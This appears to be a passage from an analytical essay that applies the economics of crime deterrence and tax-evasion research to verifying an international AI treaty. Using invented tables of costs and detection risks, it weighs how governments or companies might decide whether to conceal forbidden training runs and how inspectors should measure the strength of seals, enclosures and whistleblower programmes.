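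This reasoning comes from the economics of law enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, criminals have different costs and benefits from other people but the same basic motivation. The expected utility of an offence is

EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

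where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment converted into money, and U the satisfaction the offender gets from each amount. The offender in this formula keeps Y and pays f out of it. A treaty evader caught in time also loses the forbidden model, so its f is V + L.

The evader's rule assumes that the evading government is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. If offenders are risk-neutral, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment deters them just as well. Catching offenders is expensive, while a fine costs little to impose, so Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to convict very few and punish them very severely.

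In 1972 the economists Allingham and Sandmo applied similar reasoning to tax evasion. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to declare, and the tax authority may discover the rest and tax it at a higher penalty rate. If the tax rate is 30 percent and the penalty rate is 60 percent, hiding a dollar saves money on average whenever the probability of discovery is below 50 percent.

Offenders in these basic models don't spend money on concealment. Schechter and Smith built on Becker's work by adding the price of an exploit. C(q) also includes whatever the evader spends to make detection less likely.

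### Paying to stay hidden

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that the highest possible fine is not always best when offenders can spend resources to avoid getting caught. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* describes the probability of detection in this model as rising with the regulator's monitoring and falling with the offender's efforts to avoid it. A heavier fine makes those efforts more worthwhile. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, calls this the detection avoidance principle. For example, a longer prison sentence for securities fraud deters some fraud but leads the remaining fraudsters to hide their fraud more carefully.

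The evader's rule likewise implies that a larger penalty raises what the evader will pay for concealment, because lowering the risk of detection by some amount is worth that amount multiplied by V + L. At the invented site, defeating all three layers costs $75 million and cuts the risk from 0.946 to 0.10, which is worthwhile only if V + L exceeds about $89 million. An evader with less at stake will either not cheat or cheat without trying to defeat the layers.

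How well a larger penalty works depends on how cheaply the evader can keep lowering its risk. Suppose, at a different site, the risk starts at 0.946 and each further $20 million of concealment halves it. If h is the price of a halving, the evader does best at

q = h / ((V + L) · ln 2)

The table gives the results for a violation worth $500 million.

| Penalty L | Price of halving the risk | Risk the evader chooses | Spending on concealment | Average gain from cheating |
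|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1B | $20M | 1.9% | $112M | $359M |
| $2B | $20M | 1.2% | $127M | $344M |
| $1B | $40M | 3.8% | $185M | $257M |

Doubling the penalty adds only $15 million to the evader's costs, because the evader responds by hiding better, whereas doubling the price of concealment adds about $100 million. At the original site, where no amount of spending brings the risk below 0.10, raising the penalty by $1 billion also adds $100 million. Penalties therefore work much better when the evader can't control part of the risk, such as the chance that someone at the site talks.

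*Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows with a model that more punishment or enforcement may even increase crime. In the model from *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006), tougher policies can reduce arrests while possibly increasing crime.

Under the evader's rule, this can happen if the evader chooses between violations of different sizes, but not if only one violation is possible, because a larger L makes every way of committing that violation less attractive. Suppose a small training run is worth $100 million and has a 30 percent risk of detection without concealment. A large run is worth $200 million and needs $140 million of concealment to bring its risk down to 10 percent.

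| Penalty L | Average gain from the small run | Average gain from the large run |
|---|---|---|
| $100M | $40M | $30M |
| $200M | $10M | $20M |
| $400M | −$50M | $0 |

Doubling the penalty from $100 million to $200 million moves the evader from the small run to the large one. Removing the gain from both takes a penalty of at least $400 million. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find a similar effect in a model of price-fixing, where a higher fine can lead a cartel to overcharge customers by more, but only if the authorities run a leniency programme, which spares members who confess. These results are all theoretical, so they show that harsher penalties can backfire but not how often.

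A treaty could also punish the concealment itself, for example with a separate sanction for tampering with a seal. Sanchirico doubts that this works well, because it gives those who still tamper a reason to hide the tampering better. He prefers procedures that make concealment harder, including ones that exploit how easily groups of conspirators fall apart. Tabbach and Nussim's *Controlling Avoidance* finds that regulating or taxing avoidance in advance, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid. Under an AI treaty, one such measure would be export controls on machines for editing chip circuits.

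### What American tax audits missed

Tax authorities have far more data on evasion than any treaty body will, and their experience shows how concealment can distort a measured detection rate. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examines random audits of 105,167 American taxpayers for 2006 to 2013. Auditors found unreported income equal to about 4 to 5 percent of true income in most income groups, but less than 1 percent among the richest 0.01 percent.

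The random audits made the richest taxpayers look more honest than other evidence suggested. The audits had missed almost all evasion through hidden foreign accounts. Enforcement campaigns between 2009 and 2012 had led many Americans to disclose such accounts, and the very rich were greatly over-represented among them. Separate audits of S corporations, private businesses whose owners pay the tax on their profits, found that these businesses had failed to report about 20 percent of their net income. That was five times the rate the audits of individuals had found for such income.

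Adding these hidden forms of evasion raises the unreported share of the top 1 percent's true income from 2.3 percent to between 5.6 and 14.9 percent, depending on the assumptions. That wide range shows how hard it is to correct a detection rate afterwards, even with thousands of audits.

To explain the pattern, Guyton and colleagues add a fixed cost of concealment to Allingham and Sandmo's model. A hypothetical $50,000 scheme would not be worthwhile for someone who would save $20,000 in tax, but it would be for someone who would save $5 million. Auditing the rich frequently makes such schemes more attractive to them if the auditors can't see through the schemes. Similarly, an inspectorate that measured its detection rate on small or careless violators would overestimate its chance of catching a state. With an estimate of what concealment costs, inspectors could at least judge which evaders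 could afford it.

The tax authority tries to allow for evasion that auditors miss by comparing auditors with one another and assuming that the best find everything. Guyton and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for the richest taxpayers, because even thorough auditors were unlikely to find offshore accounts. A treaty body that compared its inspectors would have the same problem if there were a way to open a seal that none of them could detect.

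### Testing the rule at the invented site

At the invented site, the evader pays $75 million to reduce its risk of detection to 0.10. If getting caught would cost it $1 billion, cheating is profitable on average once V exceeds about $194 million. The next table shows the evader's average gain for three values of V with these figures, with a tenfold higher evasion cost, and with a detection risk of 0.5.

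| Value of undetected cheating | C = $75M, q = 0.1 | C = $750M, q = 0.1 | C = $75M, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100M | −$85M | −$760M | −$525M |
| $500M | $275M | −$400M | −$325M |
| $10B | $8.83B | $8.15B | $4.43B |

When the violation is worth $500 million, neither measure is robust. Inspectors who thought evasion cost $750 million, or that the evader faced a 50 percent risk of detection, would wrongly conclude the site was safe. The evader is deterred in all three cases if the violation is worth $100 million, and cheats in all three if it is worth $10 billion.

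In the $10 billion case, the treaty parties would need a penalty of about $89 billion to deter evasion, using the original figures. The penalty would still have to be $82.5 billion if evasion cost ten times as much, but only $9.9 billion if the probability of detection were 0.5.

An error of one percentage point in q changes the evader's average gain by 1 percent of V + L. With $500 million to gain and $1 billion to lose, that is $15 million. With $10 billion to gain and the same loss, it is $110 million, which is more than the entire $75 million cost of evasion. When V + L is about $1.7 billion, mistaking a q of 0.1 for 0.5 matters as much as mistaking a cost of $75 million for $750 million. When V + L is larger, the error in q matters more.

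So a cost figure is more robust than a detection probability when the stakes are high, but that robustness isn't useful. A tenfold error in the cost doesn't change the decision whether to cheat, because the cost hardly affects it. Detection probability is less robust because the decision depends so heavily on it. With $10 billion to gain and $80 billion to lose, cheating pays at a 10 percent risk of detection but not at 11.1 percent, and no panel of experts could reliably tell those two risks apart.

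Many states would probably be in the high-stakes group, since a government might value a strategic lead in AI at far more than $75 million. With $10 billion to gain and $1 billion to lose, the evader would give up only if evasion at a 0.10 risk of detection cost more than $8.9 billion. Inspectors couldn't raise the cost that far by hardening the declared site if the evader could use the secret data centre instead, at the same risk, for $600 million. A company training a model for profit has less to gain, so a $50 million difference in the cost of evasion could determine whether it evades.

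### Undiscovered attacks and shared weaknesses

The next table shows how much harder it becomes to deter evasion at the invented site if inspectors have missed a cheap attack, such as one that uses the key two layers share.

| What the inspectors have missed | True cost | True risk | Cheating pays if V exceeds (L = $1B) | Penalty needed if V = $10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $75M | 0.10 | $194M | $89B |
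| The key that two layers share | $52M | 0.10 | $169M | $89B |
| A method that defeats all three layers for $5M | $5M | 0.10 | $117M | $90B |
| The same method, used by so few people that the risk is 0.01 | $5M | 0.01 | $15M | $990B |

The shared key and the cheap method matter to an evader who stands to gain between about $117 million and $194 million, but hardly matter to one who stands to gain $10 billion. The last case is much worse, almost entirely because the risk of detection is lower. An analyst who finds a new attack should therefore ask how many people it takes as well as how much it costs.

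Inspectors would make an even larger mistake if they used the detection probability of layers that the evader leaves alone. At the invented site, that probability is 0.946, which implies that a penalty of about $570 million would deter a government with $10 billion to gain. The penalty actually needed is over 150 times as large. The tax audits had the same weakness, because their detection rate came mostly from evaders who had not paid for good concealment. A worst-case detection probability avoids this mistake, but inspectors need cost estimates to base it on.

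### Sceptics and interested parties

A sceptic can refute a cost estimate by carrying out the attack for less. Refuting a detection probability is harder because the sceptic has to know how many violations the inspectors missed. The tax researchers could do this only because many taxpayers later disclosed accounts that the auditors had not found. A treaty body could plant violations, for instance by having a trusted team open some enclosures without telling the inspectors which ones, and then count how many the inspectors notice. This tests the inspectors' attention well and produces a real frequency instead of a panel's guess. But it covers only the methods that the trusted team knows, so it would miss an undiscovered attack, as a cost estimate would.

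Several parties may want a misleading figure. The manufacturer of a seal wants it to look strong, the inspected government may want fewer visits, and an opponent of the treaty may want verification to look hopeless. Suppose an evader would gain $500 million if undetected and lose $1 billion if caught. An estimator who wanted the site to look safe would have to inflate the estimated cost of evasion from $75 million to $350 million, or the estimated probability of detection from 10 to 28 percent.

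The first of these changes is still possible in an itemised estimate, but it is easier to spot. Lowering a search's estimated chance of finding a way into the enclosures from one in four to about one in 140 would add the whole $275 million, but a reviewer would know which entry to question. If a panel raised its detection probability instead, the reviewer would have no such entry to examine.

Manipulating the probability is easier still when the stakes are high. In the case with $10 billion to gain and $80 billion to lose, an estimator could make the site look safe by raising the probability from 10 percent to just over 11, whereas the cost would have to rise from $75 million to $1 billion. When a decision depends on such a small difference in probability, the parties should give little weight to a panel's judgement and rely where they can on random sampling and planted violations. Even these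 methods would need thousands of trials to distinguish 10 percent from 11, so it is safer to set the penalty well above the calculated minimum.

### When each measure is enough

A cost figure is most useful for comparing two protections that leave the evader with the same risk of detection. If one enclosure costs $40 million to defeat and another $80 million, both at a risk of 0.10, the second is at least as good whatever the evader hopes to gain (V) or fears to lose (L), so inspectors can choose between them without estimating either. The ranking also stays the same if both costs are wrong by the same factor. Cost also matters when the evader has a fixed budget, however valuable the forbidden model would be.

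A detection probability is most useful when the stakes are far above the cost of evasion and the evader can do little to lower the risk. Random sampling of chips comes close to this if the logs are accurate. So does the risk that people at the site will talk, although careful vetting can reduce it.

Neither figure is enough to choose between designs that leave the evader different options. Suppose the inspectors can afford only one of two designs. The first is the existing site with its whistleblower programme, where the evader can't bring its risk of detection below 0.10. The second has much stronger enclosures but no whistleblower programme, so the evader can cut its risk from 0.10 to 0.01 for a further $50 million. These figures are invented.

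| Design | Cost at a risk of 0.10 | Cost at a risk of 0.01 | Evader's best average gain if V = $300M, L = $1B | Evader's best average gain if V = $10B, L = $100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programme | $75M | Impossible | $95M | −$1.1B |
| Stronger enclosures | $300M | $350M | −$63M | $8.6B |

The stronger enclosures are four times as good when judged by the cost at a risk of 0.10. They deter the evader with $300 million to gain, which the whistleblower programme does not. But the evader with $10 billion to gain would pay $350 million to reduce the risk to 0.01, and only the whistleblower programme deters it. The evasion cost curve shows both the $300 million and the option of a much lower risk, so the parties can choose the design that deters the evader they are worried about.

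The curve takes more work, and each step can be wrong in two ways because inspectors have to estimate both a cost and a probability. Readers might also assume a smooth line is more precise than the estimates behind it. Inspectors could instead publish a range of costs at three levels of risk, such as 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, which would have been enough to reveal the weakness of the second design.

### Stakes that have no price

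V may include military advantage and prestige, and L may include sanctions, lost alliances and the risk of war, so neither is really a sum of money. Becker handled a similar difficulty by converting each punishment into its monetary equivalent, while noting that the same prison sentence costs more to someone who could earn more outside. The conversion is much harder for a government. Two governments could value the same sanctions very differently, and one government's valuation may change after an election.

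When the stakes are far above the cost of evasion, the parties can avoid the conversion. If C(q) is small enough to ignore, the rule becomes a ratio, and cheating doesn't pay if

L / V > (1 − q) / q

If the probability of detection is 0.10, a government is deterred from evading only if getting caught is at least nine times as bad for it as success would be good. The minimum ratio is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 99 at 0.01. Negotiators can discuss whether a proposed punishment meets this ratio without putting a price on either the punishment or success.

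The size of the penalty, L, is also uncertain because no court can impose it. Schechter and Smith regarded jurisdiction as a serious obstacle to punishing foreign thieves, and they expected terrorists to believe they have less to lose from getting caught. Punishing a state depends on other governments, which may hesitate if the evidence is a broken seal that could have an innocent explanation. Suppose inspectors detect half of all violations but the other parties act on only one detection in five. If a violation that nobody acts on succeeds, the evader's effective risk of punishment is 0.10, and the penalty needed to deter the $10 billion violation rises from $9.9 billion back to $89 billion. False alarms make this worse, because governments that have seen many of them will be slower to act on a real violation.

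Late detection weakens deterrence in another way. An evader that has already copied the forbidden model keeps V even if caught, so the rule becomes V − C(q) − qL > 0. At a risk of 0.5, the penalty needed to deter the $10 billion violation doubles to about $20 billion.

The rule also compares cheating only with compliance. In Becker's theory, an offender compares the offence with every other use of the same resources, which for a state may include leaving the treaty openly. If a government would gain $2 billion from withdrawing, after sanctions, it will cheat only if it would gain more by cheating. Making cheating unattractive would then lead it to withdraw and train the model anyway.

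Some evidence suggests that individuals respond to detection and punishment roughly as the theory predicts. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote examined a series of traffic experiments and found that both higher fines and a higher chance of getting caught deterred drivers, including those with convictions for violent crimes. But people may not treat the two as interchangeable. In experiments described in the American Technion Society's *High-Tech Future*, participants could repeatedly report false results for extra money, and frequent checks with small fines reduced cheating much more than rare checks with large fines. This favours detection over severity, but the participants made many small decisions and could learn from each fine, which a government deciding once whether to start a secret programme cannot do.

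States may not calculate this way. An agency might begin a forbidden project without telling the leaders who would bear the consequences, or a leader facing a crisis might accept a gamble that loses on average. A government that suspects its rival of cheating may also value its own secret programme more highly, because falling behind would be dangerous. Good verification at the rival's sites can reduce that suspicion, and so lower V, without making the government's own violations more expensive or easier to detect.
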